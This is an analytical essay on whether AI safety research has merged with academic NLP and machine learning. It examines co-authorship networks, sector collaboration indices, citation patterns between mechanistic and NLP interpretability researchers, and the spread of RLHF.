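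Their measure of centrality for institutions, called eigenvector centrality, gives a high score to an institution whose partners also have high scores. A link between institutions A and B on a given paper has a weight of

ln(1 + authors from A × authors from B)

so ten authors split evenly between two institutions produce a weight of ln(26) = 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other produce ln(10) = 2.3. A company that publishes mostly with its own staff will have few such links however many papers it writes. The low ranking of the three companies therefore does support the claim that they are insular, at least in this collection.

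### Do long author lists explain the single component?

Long author lists could produce most of the 95% figure, so it is not necessarily strong evidence of a connected field. The collection has about nine different authors per paper, and the average author list must be longer because some people wrote several papers.

Suppose each paper has ten authors, and one author in seven wrote two papers while everyone else wrote one. The authors with two papers then fill a quarter of the places on author lists. If we reach a paper through one of its authors, an average of 9/4 = 2.25 of the other nine lead to another paper. Each of those papers leads to 2.25 more on average, so the number of papers reached keeps growing. Even if authors joined papers at random, about 91% of authors would end up in one connected component.

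With four authors on each paper, the same calculation gives 3/4. Each paper then leads to less than one other on average, so the chains soon end and the network splits into small groups. In this example, people are equally likely to write a second paper in both cases, so the number of authors per paper determines whether the field looks united or fragmented.

Real author lists vary in length, and a few very long ones would make a large component even more likely. The students used the square-root formula to give less weight to links from papers with many authors, but this doesn't affect the component because even the weakest link connects two people. Their way of finding papers also favours a connected network, because each paper they added by a prominent researcher already in the collection was certain to attach to the rest.

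A component is also a poor test of collaboration between sectors because one joint paper can connect two large groups. A more useful test would be to remove the papers with the longest author lists and see how quickly the component breaks up. The students have published their list of papers, so others could try this.

### Who holds the network together?

Researchers with more than one affiliation make up less than 10% of the network, but more than 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness, the measure used to identify bridge authors. Most of these researchers changed employers mid-career. The students conclude that a small group of these researchers keeps the field connected.

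These percentages are consistent only if the top group is smaller than a quarter of the network. Ten per cent of the 1,815 authors is about 181 people. If they make up more than 60% of the top group, that group can have at most about 300 members, whereas a quarter of the network would be 454. The group is probably smaller because many authors are tied with a betweenness of zero, which leaves far fewer than a quarter above the 75th percentile.

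Anyone with only one paper in the collection has a betweenness of zero, because all their co-authors are already linked directly to each other. The "top quarter" would then be more or less everyone who wrote at least two of the papers. An author also usually needs two papers to show two affiliations, so researchers with several affiliations would be overrepresented in that quarter even if changing jobs had no effect on whom they wrote with. A fair comparison would set them against authors who wrote the same number of papers but stayed with one employer.

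Job changes can also make the two sectors look closer than they are. If a researcher writes a paper with university colleagues in 2019, moves to a company and writes another with new colleagues in 2023, that person links the two groups in the network. But neither paper had authors from both sectors, and the university colleagues may never have worked with anyone at the company. Such cases can't be separated from real collaboration when one network combines eleven years of papers.

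The students also report an assortativity of 0.087 for the network of institutions. They seem to have grouped the institutions by type, such as university, company and non-profit. If so, institutions that collaborate choose partners of other types almost as often as chance would predict.

Companies could be very insular and still produce this result. A paper written entirely at one company creates no link between institutions, so it doesn't affect the figure. If a company published nine papers alone and a tenth with a university, its only link in this network would be to the university. A few papers with many participating institutions could also strongly affect the figure, since a paper with authors from 30 institutions creates 435 links. The assortativity of the author network would be more informative because it would include papers written within one institution, but the students don't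 report it.

### Is AI safety a "trading zone"?

The students describe AI safety as a trading zone, where different kinds of institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain independent. They argue that dense clusters of similar institutions, with links between the clusters, would be surprising in either a unified field or two separate communities that overlap.

The distinct clusters in the author network fit this description, but two overlapping communities would also have dense clusters with some links between them. The study has no comparison that could distinguish between these possibilities. The students have considered adding another area of computer science or a different technology with strong ties to industry, such as blockchain, which would help show whether AI safety is unusual. Co-authorship also can't show an exchange of money or legitimacy, so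 that part of the idea needs other evidence.

Readers on LessWrong objected mainly to the choice of papers. One pointed out that MATS, a mentoring programme, has contributed to about 185 papers, and expected that including similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. The mentors in these programmes come from other institutions, which might explain why universities look so central.

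Thieser and her colleague accepted that this could be a problem. A doctoral student who spends a summer working with a company researcher through MATS may list only a university on the paper. The network would then show a university and a company working together, even though the university had no part in the project. They promised to check how many of their authors had fellowship connections, and to compare their results with those from a larger, less selective collection.

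Another reader thought the collection reflected what LessWrong, Russell's centre and the writers of two reading lists regard as canonical. As an example of what it omits, the reader noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone. Thieser replied that any hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinion and asked which people or institutions would balance the collection. Thieser had considered using citations but found it hard to decide how to adjust for a paper's age and how to interpret a citation, which may be approving or critical.

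A larger collection would be better, but it could change the picture in either direction. The safety field could look more connected if the collection added fellowship papers, whose mentors work with many different students, or less connected if it added papers by academics who have never used the Alignment Forum and have no links to the present network. Those academics matter more to the question of a merger, but a canon compiled largely from the safety community's own recommendations is likely to leave them out.

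### How often the sectors work together across AI

For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 preprints from the AI section of arXiv, covering January 2021 to December 2025. They used a language model to label each one as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. A mixed paper has at least one university affiliation and one company affiliation. In a test on 100 papers, the model's labels were 93% accurate.

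They then calculated what they call the Normalized Collaboration Index:

NCI = observed share of mixed papers / share expected from random mixing

The expected share comes from the formula given earlier for mixed papers, 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of academics among all authors. The published formula has an extra term for authors in neither sector, but that term is zero because Maganur and Kejriwal define the shares of academics and company researchers to add up to 1.

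For example, if 80% of authors are academics and every paper has four authors, random mixing gives

1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 59%

If only 30% of papers really have both university and company authors, the index is 0.30/0.59 = 0.51, which means these papers are about half as common as they would be by chance.

The index for AI stayed below 1 in every month of the five years, usually between 0.23 and 0.37. These values are too low because the model could not identify the sector of about a third of the papers. Those papers are included in the total but can't count as mixed, which lowers the observed share without changing the expected share.

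To correct for this, Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of the unidentified papers from each year by hand and assigned the rest in the same proportions. This raised the monthly index to between about 0.33 and 0.47. The last two columns of the table are percentages worked out from their published counts.

| Year | Preprints | Average number of authors | Mixed papers before correction | Mixed papers after correction |
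|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 4.4 | 20.2% | 26.6% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 4.6 | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 5.0 | 21.2% | 24.6% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 5.3 | 19.4% | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 5.5 | 16.6% | 27.6% |

The uncorrected share of mixed papers fell after 2022, but the corrected share is almost flat, with a small rise in 2025. That rise depends on only 50 papers checked for the year, of which 30% were mixed, so the corrected figure could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. The data for December 2025 were also incomplete, and Maganur and Kejriwal left that month out when they judged the trend.

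The exact level of the index is also unreliable because Maganur and Kejriwal didn't know which authors on mixed papers worked for a company, so they assumed that half did. Judging by their paper counts and average team sizes, this makes about 28% of all authors company researchers. If only one in seven authors on mixed papers worked for a company, the overall figure would be 16%. Random mixing would then make 50% of four-author papers mixed instead of 73%, and the index would rise by nearly half but still be well below 1.

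A value below 1 isn't surprising. Researchers mostly write with people they see every day, so two universities in different cities would probably score below 1 as well. The trend is more informative than the level, and it shows no sustained rise after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The number of mixed papers grew several times over, but so did the total. A simple count of mixed papers would hide the fact that the two groups grew side by side.

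Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that the divide between the sectors is deepening, and suggest that the cost of computing power may be the cause. Their index gives little support to this. It was already low before the boom in language models and stayed about as low during it, so the boom can't explain why it was low initially. Longer author lists raised the amount of mixing expected by chance, but this effect is small compared with the uncertainty about the unidentified papers.

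The results for NLP and machine learning are much the same. The median monthly index was 0.285 for computational linguistics, arXiv's category for NLP, and 0.266 for machine learning, and neither showed a significant trend. The index rose only for human-computer interaction, where it started lower. These medians cover only papers with AI as their main category and the other field as an additional label, so they leave out many papers that NLP researchers would consider central.

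### Do some fields work more with companies?

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that the share with "industry collaboration" differed greatly between fields. In 2020–2024, it was 11.4% in machine learning and around 25% in general AI. In research on the web and information retrieval, it stayed between 40% and 60% for most of the period since 2000. In NLP, it grew only slightly.

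These shares aren't corrected for the number of authors or the number of company researchers in each field. They also don't measure collaboration. Li and colleagues searched authors' affiliations for 171 keywords, such as "inc", "ltd" and "Google", and counted a paper if at least one author matched. A paper written entirely by Google staff counts as industry collaboration, so a field in which companies did a lot of research alone would look highly collaborative.

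This also undermines their explanation for machine learning, where the share fell sharply in 2020–2024. They suggest that companies built up their own research teams and needed academics less. But papers from those teams would still have counted, so the share would have fallen only if the teams published little or if the number of papers by other researchers grew faster.

Missing data may be a simpler explanation. The study includes 23,135 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2000 to mid-2024. The conference count described earlier includes nearly that many accepted papers from the same three conferences in 2019–2023 alone. The study's information about employers also has gaps and errors. In a list of the most-cited papers, Li and colleagues give no institution for BERT, a language model from Google, and attribute another well-known paper, by researchers at the Technical University of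 Darmstadt, to a company called Ubiquitous Energy.

The 11.4% for machine learning is also hard to reconcile with the preprint data. Maganur and Kejriwal found that 20.1% of the machine learning papers in their collection were mixed, and mixed papers are only some of those with a company author. The two collections differ, but Li and colleagues' broader definition of company involvement should normally give a higher figure. Their results also combine the years 2020 to 2024, so they can't show whether collaboration changed after 2022.

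Nobody has calculated the Normalized Collaboration Index for safety papers, but counts from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS show that company researchers often join projects led by others. Google DeepMind staff were authors on 107 safety papers at these conferences from 2019 to 2026. They led 42 of them, and people elsewhere led the other 65. Some of those people may have been at other companies or in fellowship programmes rather than at universities, and the figures are not broken down by year.

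The Columbia students could calculate the index from the affiliations they have already collected, but they would need to allow for the long author lists. If 80% of authors were academics and each paper had nine authors, random mixing would give 87% of papers authors from both sectors. Even if half of the 200 papers had such a mix, the index would be only 0.58.

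## Have the two groups that study the insides of language models joined up?

A merger should be easiest to find in interpretability, because safety researchers and NLP academics in that field ask the same questions about the same language models. The two groups mostly worked separately until 2023. Since then they have organised workshops and written some papers together, and they have begun to appear at each other's venues. It is less clear whether they build on each other's results, because no published study seems to have counted the citations between them.

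### How two fields came to share a subject

The older group began in NLP. From about 2016, researchers tested what neural networks learn about language, often with probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict something, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal numbers. If a probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information. Other researchers studied single neurons, or attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word affects the next prediction. From its first edition in 2018, BlackboxNLP was one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. Researchers who had often struggled to find an audience reached a wider one through the ACL track of 2020.

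Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a series of online articles about "circuits", groups of components inside a model that together perform a task. They wanted to work out a model's algorithm from its parts, much as a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Most interpretability research on images at the time produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer. Many researchers had come to distrust these maps, and Olah later explained that the word "mechanistic" was meant to persuade them that circuits were different.

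Olah was therefore addressing vision researchers, who dominated machine learning in 2020. In the 2021 essay *Against Monodomainism*, Naomi Saphra searched Google Scholar for ICML 2020 papers and found that 541 cited CVPR, the leading vision conference, but only 169 cited ACL or its sister conferences. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, appeared in 264 papers, while two standard text collections appeared in 16. These searches are crude and cover all of machine learning rather than interpretability, but they help explain how a capable researcher could work on interpretability without having read the NLP literature.

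When the circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and began studying language models, their approach was no longer new. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it directly continued what NLP researchers were already doing. The people who joined the circuits researchers often came from outside NLP, and some came from outside machine learning. These newcomers may have taken the absence of NLP researchers from their forums as a lack of interest.

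### What "mechanistic" means

The name makes the two groups hard to count. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use "mechanistic interpretability".

| Meaning | Research that counts |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic community |
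| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models |

Induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022, meet the narrow technical definition. They are components that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and copying what followed it. An ordinary probe meets only the broad technical definition, since it shows that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Many NLP papers from before 2020 meet one or both technical definitions, although their authors had never heard of the mechanistic community.

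A search for the word "mechanistic" will find a growing number of academics in the field, because NLP researchers have adopted the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that they did so partly for practical reasons: prospective doctoral students are keen on the subject, and charities close to effective altruism have given millions of dollars for it. A professor who starts calling the same research "mechanistic" would add to the number without having read or met anyone new.

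To study a merger, an analyst needs the narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic", which depends on who wrote a paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the researchers around ACL. They classify papers by judgement and don't list which researchers belong to each group.

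If a co-authorship study assigns researchers to the ACL group because they work with people in it, most of their co-authors will belong to it too, and the network will look divided partly because of how the analyst defined the groups. Classifying researchers by how they first entered the field is safer, because later collaborations don't change the label, but it is hard to apply to someone who met both communities as a student.

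### The complaints about uncited work

In 2023, mechanistic researchers began submitting more papers to academic conferences, and NLP researchers complained on social media that the mechanistic researchers were ignoring earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote six of these critics. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling language models through their internal representations overlooked about five years of research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel said that a post left out much of the previous work on its subject and called this "not atypical".

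This evidence is historical and anecdotal. Saphra and Wiegreffe are NLP interpretability researchers, and their own papers are among the earlier work they describe. They chose the six posts to illustrate a conflict, so the posts can't show how common the neglect was. They also didn't sample mechanistic papers and check the reference lists.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that several popular guides to mechanistic interpretability began their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relied on them would miss the first five years of NLP research. They name earlier versions of methods that later became popular with mechanistic researchers, such as the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Mechanistic researchers adopted it widely after Anthropic reported promising results in 2023, but NLP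 researchers had used sparse representations to make word meanings interpretable since at least 2018.

A later paper can add something new even if an earlier one had a similar idea. For example, sparse autoencoders on a large language model could reveal things that sparse word representations could not. But the complaint is about credit and duplicated effort, and reference lists are the right evidence for that.

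### How a rediscovery would look in the citations

Activation patching is a good test case because Saphra and Wiegreffe say who used it first. The method checks whether a component of a model causes a particular answer. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves the model's internal activity from the first sentence, then runs the model on the second, replacing one component's output with the saved version. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information about the place.

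Two papers from 2020 first applied activation patching to neural networks, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues at NeurIPS and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues at BlackboxNLP. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote a popular guide that credited the technique to a paper from that year on how GPT models store facts, usually known as ROME. He treated activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME itself. This is misplaced credit rather than rediscovery, which would require someone to have invented the method again without knowing about any of these papers.

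Misplaced credit and rediscovery would produce different citation patterns. In a hypothetical set of 100 mechanistic papers from one year that use activation patching, ten cite at least one of the 2020 papers, 60 cite only ROME, and 30 cite neither ROME nor any of the 2020 papers. The 60 show misplaced credit, since their authors learned the method from a later source. Only the 30 could include rediscoveries, and some of their authors may have considered the method too familiar to need a reference.

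We must then compare the 10% of mechanistic authors who cite the original 2020 papers with NLP researchers who used the method in the same year. If half of those researchers cite the 2020 papers, mechanistic authors cite them a fifth as often. If only 12% do, most people in both groups cite a recent, well-known paper instead, and the 10% figure is weak evidence of a divide. The gap should narrow in each new year's papers as the groups come together.

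The result also depends heavily on how the analyst classifies ROME. Belinkov co-wrote both ROME and the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues. Of the 100 mechanistic papers, 70 cite NLP interpretability work on patching if ROME is counted as part of that work, but only 10 do if ROME is counted as mechanistic.

In 2024 Nanda and Geiger, with two colleagues, published a paper on how one form of activation patching can mislead researchers. Geiger then wrote a reply to it with a different group. So within two years of the guide, Nanda was working on the method with one of the first people to use it. This is a single case, but the two were collaborating on the same subject where credit had been misplaced.

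Academic researchers also took up ideas from the forums. The logit lens, which reads a model's unfinished prediction from its middle layers, first appeared in a LessWrong post in 2020, and later conference papers developed similar methods. Many citation databases don't include forum posts, so a study that relied on such a database would record mechanistic researchers borrowing from NLP but miss much of what NLP researchers borrowed from them.

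### How far interpretability reaches within NLP

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), the largest citation study of interpretability, tests critics' claim that the research has little effect on how people build language systems, rather than whether the two groups have joined up. It combines a citation network with a survey and a close reading of influential papers.

The study's citation network starts with 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences. It adds the works these papers cite and the works that cite them, using data from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. In total, the network has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The conferences had placed 477 papers in a track for interpretability and analysis, which covers any attempt to understand how NLP models behave or work internally. For papers from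 other venues, a classifier predicted the track from the title and abstract.

Interpretability papers did well by most measures. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better in that year's comparisons. Mosbach and colleagues also calculated each paper's betweenness, the measure used for bridge authors, which here is how often a paper lies on the shortest citation path between two others. The median for interpretability was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to large language models at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. If the scores are shares of all shortest paths, as is usual, the typical interpretability paper lies on about one path in eight million. It is central only compared with papers in other tracks, some of which have a median of zero.

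Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track, but the classifier exaggerates this. In a check against 556 hand-labelled papers, it recognised only 42% of the interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues say this makes their results conservative, but that isn't true of the outside citations, because a missed paper's citations to other interpretability papers appear to come from outside the track.

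Mosbach and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only papers whose track the conferences had recorded. These made 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, of which 846, or 37.1%, came from other interpretability papers. The other 62.9% came from papers in other tracks, so the main finding holds. But interpretability papers make up only 477 of the 6,994 papers in the published list of tracks, or 6.8%, so they cite one another more than five times as often as their numbers would predict. This is normal for a specialised subject, and they found that interpretability's rate of self-citation was about average among the tracks.

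Papers outside interpretability also varied a great deal in how often they cited it. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models and 1.3% of those in papers on sentiment analysis, which detects opinions and emotions in text. These percentages count only references to papers with a known track.

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. Of this outside group, 60% said the research gave them new ideas, and the typical member used its concepts "sometimes". Only nine of the 138 said it did not influence their work at all. Most respondents thought NLP would still have progressed without interpretability research, but more slowly. Those who knew the field best rated its effect lower than others did. The sample was not random. Doctoral students made up 41% of it, only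 five respondents were full professors, and people who care about interpretability were probably more likely to respond.

### Why this is not a measure of the safety community

All these figures measure interpretability's reach within NLP. At EMNLP, interpretability papers by mechanistic researchers and by linguists have the same track label, so a citation between them counts as a citation within interpretability. If the two communities had started citing each other heavily in 2023, the share of citations from inside the track would have risen, and interpretability would have looked more insular.

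The starting papers also come from the wrong places for this purpose. Mosbach and colleagues left out BlackboxNLP, the general machine learning conferences, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's online articles, and acknowledged that they might miss influential work. Papers from elsewhere could enter the network only if a citation linked them to an ACL or EMNLP paper. The data end in 2023, when mechanistic researchers began to engage more deliberately with academic conferences, and the main results combine several years.

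Respondents to the survey could name papers that had influenced them, and 29 papers came up more than once. Mosbach and colleagues classified five of these (17.2%) as mechanistic interpretability. Some NLP researchers were therefore reading this work by early 2024, but the number is too small to measure a trend. Twenty-one respondents selected "safety" as a research area, but this doesn't place them in the safety community, because the category covered privacy, security, misinformation and adversarial attacks.

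*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2025) used a language model to characterise thousands of papers from several research fields. It found that people outside NLP rarely use explanations of a model's internal components, the mechanistic community's main interest.

### Influential papers cite interpretability without depending on it

Mosbach and colleagues examined the titles and abstracts of 556 papers: the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, the 50 most-cited other papers, and 456 others that Semantic Scholar had automatically labelled as "highly influenced" by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers.

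More than a third of the 456 papers proposed new methods. For example, studies of how language models learn from examples in a prompt led to new ways of choosing the examples. This is good evidence that interpretability sometimes changes what others build, but it can't show how often, because Mosbach and colleagues selected papers that interpretability had influenced.

The 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability mostly introduced popular models, methods and datasets. They often cited interpretability research, but 28 of them had no "highly influential" citation to any of it. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings without being driven by them. The other 22 papers did have such a citation, which is a fairly large number for a single subfield. The study gives no comparable count for translation or dialogue research,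 so the conclusion depends partly on how many one expected.

Researchers also cited the leading interpretability papers more often for background than for methods. For example, a paper can open by citing the finding that language models store facts in their middle layers, even if its own research doesn't depend on that finding. If mechanistic and NLP researchers have begun to cite each other this way, their cross-citation rate will rise even though neither group has changed its research. A study of the two communities should count citations for methods separately, which would take little extra work because Semantic Scholar already labels them.

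### Joint workshops and papers since 2024

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe saw signs that the two groups were coming together. Established NLP researchers were speaking at mechanistic interpretability workshops, and some academics with ties to the field were promoting tools from linguistics and cognitive science. But mechanistic researchers were still largely absent from specialised NLP venues, as Nanda had conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023. One obstacle was ACL's restriction on preprints, which it had lifted by 2024.

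The main mechanistic workshop is now a joint effort. Nanda organised its first edition, at ICML 2024, with the NLP researcher Mor Geva, Geiger and others. The programme of NeurIPS (2025) lists Nanda, Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe among the organisers of the second, so one of the two people who described the divide helped to run a workshop for both groups. More than 600 people attended the second edition, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) describes the event as non-archival, meaning that it publishes no formal proceedings, so citation studies could easily miss work presented there.

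Mechanistic research has also reached the NLP venues. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) list it first among the topics. One of the 28 full papers presented software for finding circuits, and two of its four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, worked at Anthropic. The workshop's competition that year was about locating circuits and causal variables in language models. It extended a benchmark for mechanistic methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

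That benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), was a joint project. Its 23 authors include Belinkov and three other organisers of BlackboxNLP, along with Wiegreffe and Iván Arcuschin, who later proposed the ICML workshop. The benchmark compares methods on the same tasks and models, so researchers from either tradition can find out whether a new technique improves on an old one. A shared test could reduce duplicated work even if authors continued to overlook each other's papers.

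In 2026 the ACL's main conference accepted *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which calls for guidelines and continuing collaborative review. Its authors include Fazl Barez, another organiser of the first mechanistic workshop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for what it can offer AI safety. Its 27 authors include Saphra, Geva, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a researcher with a post at Anthropic.

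These author lists are evidence of contact, but a co-authorship network can exaggerate it. If every pair of co-authors counts as one full link, the benchmark and the survey together add 604 links (253 and 351), many of them between people who may have worked on separate parts. Geiger, Geva, Belinkov and Wiegreffe also connect several of the workshops and papers described here, and most members of both groups may still write only with the colleagues they already had.

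The two groups have also kept separate workshops. The ninth edition of BlackboxNLP (2026), attached to the EMNLP conference, had eight organisers, all at universities or academic institutes. The mechanistic interpretability workshop continued to meet at the general machine learning conferences.

Some of the apparent convergence is a change of name. Aaron Mueller and colleagues described *The Quest for the Right Mediator* as a survey of "causal interpretability" in a 2024 preprint. When *Computational Linguistics* published the paper in 2026, its subtitle referred to "mechanistic interpretability for NLP". In a talk at the Interplay Workshop in October 2025, John Hewitt, a Columbia professor known for research on probes, described work in the workshop's area as "alignment research". Either case could reflect a new interest in the other community's questions or just a new description of existing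 research.

### How recent surveys treat the older literature

Surveys offer another sign of change, because newcomers use them to decide what to read. Barez and colleagues trace the history of mechanistic interpretability back to neural network research of the 1980s and discuss the NLP literature on probes at length. They say that scattered research communities "increasingly converged under this term". They took part in the convergence themselves, and their claim is about the term. Their survey does show that mechanistic and NLP researchers can now agree on a common history, which the guides of 2022 did not offer.

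*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) says that the dispute between the two groups led to a productive dialogue in which both began to integrate their methods. It gives no measurements to support this. It also describes the groups as united by the goal of AI safety, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe name concern about catastrophic risk as something that set many mechanistic researchers apart.

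Other reviews focus less on older work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) covers work since 2018, which includes much of the NLP research that the earlier guides left out. But it concentrates on 2025 and 2026, and excludes "outdated works" unless they are relevant to the field's foundations or recent methods. Many readers will therefore learn about an older method mainly through recent papers that use it, which is how activation patching came to be credited to the wrong source.

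### The count that is still missing

The nearest recent citation count, *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), compares NLP, machine learning and computer vision as whole fields from 2015 to 2024. Papers in each field cited their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Nearly all the citation rates between fields were well below chance, and NLP was the most isolated. Mechanistic researchers prefer machine learning conferences and NLP researchers prefer ACL, so this pattern is consistent with the two groups still overlooking each other. But interpretability is a small part of all three fields, and the two groups could cite each other often without noticeably changing the totals.

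Researchers in another area have already designed a suitable test. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) examines 181 works on drawing conclusions from tables of data, a problem that goes by several names. It labels each work by the name it uses and measures whether authors mostly cite others who use the same one. A similar study of interpretability could take papers on activation patching, probing and sparse autoencoders, label the lead authors by how they entered the field, and measure whether they mostly cite others who entered the same way, for each year from 2021.

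Some of the data needed to answer this question is available. *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system for interpretability research, uses a collection of about 13,000 studies organised by the mechanisms they describe, partly because researchers often use different terms for closely related mechanisms. The collection also includes some blog posts that academic databases don't index. It doesn't label the two communities, but it could help an analyst find papers on the same mechanism that don't cite each other.

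The source of the citation data would matter a great deal. The analysis of research on tables found 999 citations among its 181 works, most of them by extracting reference lists from the papers. Semantic Scholar, which Mosbach and colleagues used, had 809 citations between the same works. OpenAlex, the main source of papers for *Mechanist*, had only 109. Missing references could therefore lead an analyst who relied on OpenAlex alone to conclude wrongly that two groups ignore each other.

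## Did learning from human feedback join safety research with RL and NLP?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the strongest case for a merger, because it has roots in safety research and is now standard in training language models. It also brought RL and NLP closer together. It is much less clear that RLHF brought academics closer to the safety community, because no published study seems to have measured co-authorship or citations between that community and RL researchers.

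### From simulated robots to language models

For many tasks nobody can supply the numerical reward that RL normally needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a paragraph of text, which people can't score meaningfully, although they can reliably say which of two versions is better.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on comparisons of this kind. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The system then learned a reward function r that would explain the choices, using the standard assumption that

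P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) is the total reward for clip A. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Ordinary RL then trained the agent to earn as much of the learned reward as possible. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements, with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

The six authors worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and none gave a university affiliation. Christiano and Leike were safety researchers, but none of the keywords on the paper's conference page mentions safety. The keywords include game playing, robotics, and ranking and preference learning.

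The method also had academic predecessors. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one reviewer expected the paper to attract a lot of attention, a second considered it a trivial extension of existing methods, and a third found it "rather incremental" compared with earlier research on preference-based RL. Safety researchers had therefore drawn on academic RL before academics adopted RLHF from them.

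The two groups also wrote some papers together before 2022. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan*, a list of Leike's publications, includes a 2020 paper with Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, two of the Berkeley professors prominent in the 2022 "agent alignment" cluster. Leike also wrote a paper that year with Stuart Armstrong, one of the most prolific authors on the Alignment Forum. Levine and Armstrong were therefore no more than two steps apart in the co-authorship network. One researcher's publications can't show how common such links were, but they do show that a study of change after 2022 shouldn't assume there were none before.

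The method reached a much larger audience through language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to make OpenAI's models do what users asked. All 20 authors, including Christiano and Leike, are listed under OpenAI. The 2017 paper's main arXiv category was machine learning, within statistics, but Leike submitted the 2022 paper under "computation and language", the category for NLP.

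Anthropic published two related papers in 2021 and 2022. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown from the 2017 team co-wrote the second, along with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who were central to mechanistic interpretability. A small group of company researchers thus produced several of the papers that made RLHF popular. University researchers could learn the method by reading these papers, without co-writing any with that group.

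In 2023 a Stanford team introduced one of the most popular later versions, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The team included Christopher Manning, a leading NLP professor, and Chelsea Finn, who is known for research on RL and robotics. Their paper joined NLP and RL but involved no safety organisation.

Citation counts confirm that the company papers were influential, but they differ too much between databases to support finer comparisons. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the 2017 paper, OpenAI's 2022 paper and the two from Anthropic each have more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. Strauss and colleagues put the OpenAI paper's count at about 13,000 in 2025. In spring 2026, a personal website listed 19,484 citations for the same paper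 without naming a database, while another website listed 4,260, apparently from OpenAlex.

### What the keyword counts measure

The fullest yearly figures come from the genealogy of AI safety published on LessWrong in July 2026. It combines a table of 323 events, such as grants and the founding of organisations, with counts of arXiv preprints on 23 research directions. For each direction, it searches titles and abstracts in relevant arXiv categories for a set of related phrases and counts the matching papers by submission date. The RLHF search also covers reward models, DPO and preference optimization.

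Adding up the 23 counts would count many papers more than once, so the author ran one combined search for safety-specific phrases, counting each paper once. The author considers the result the most reliable figure for the whole field.

| Year | RLHF and preference optimization | Interpretability | Safety papers without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
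| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |
| Growth, 2021–2025 | 71-fold | 9.5-fold | 10.9-fold |
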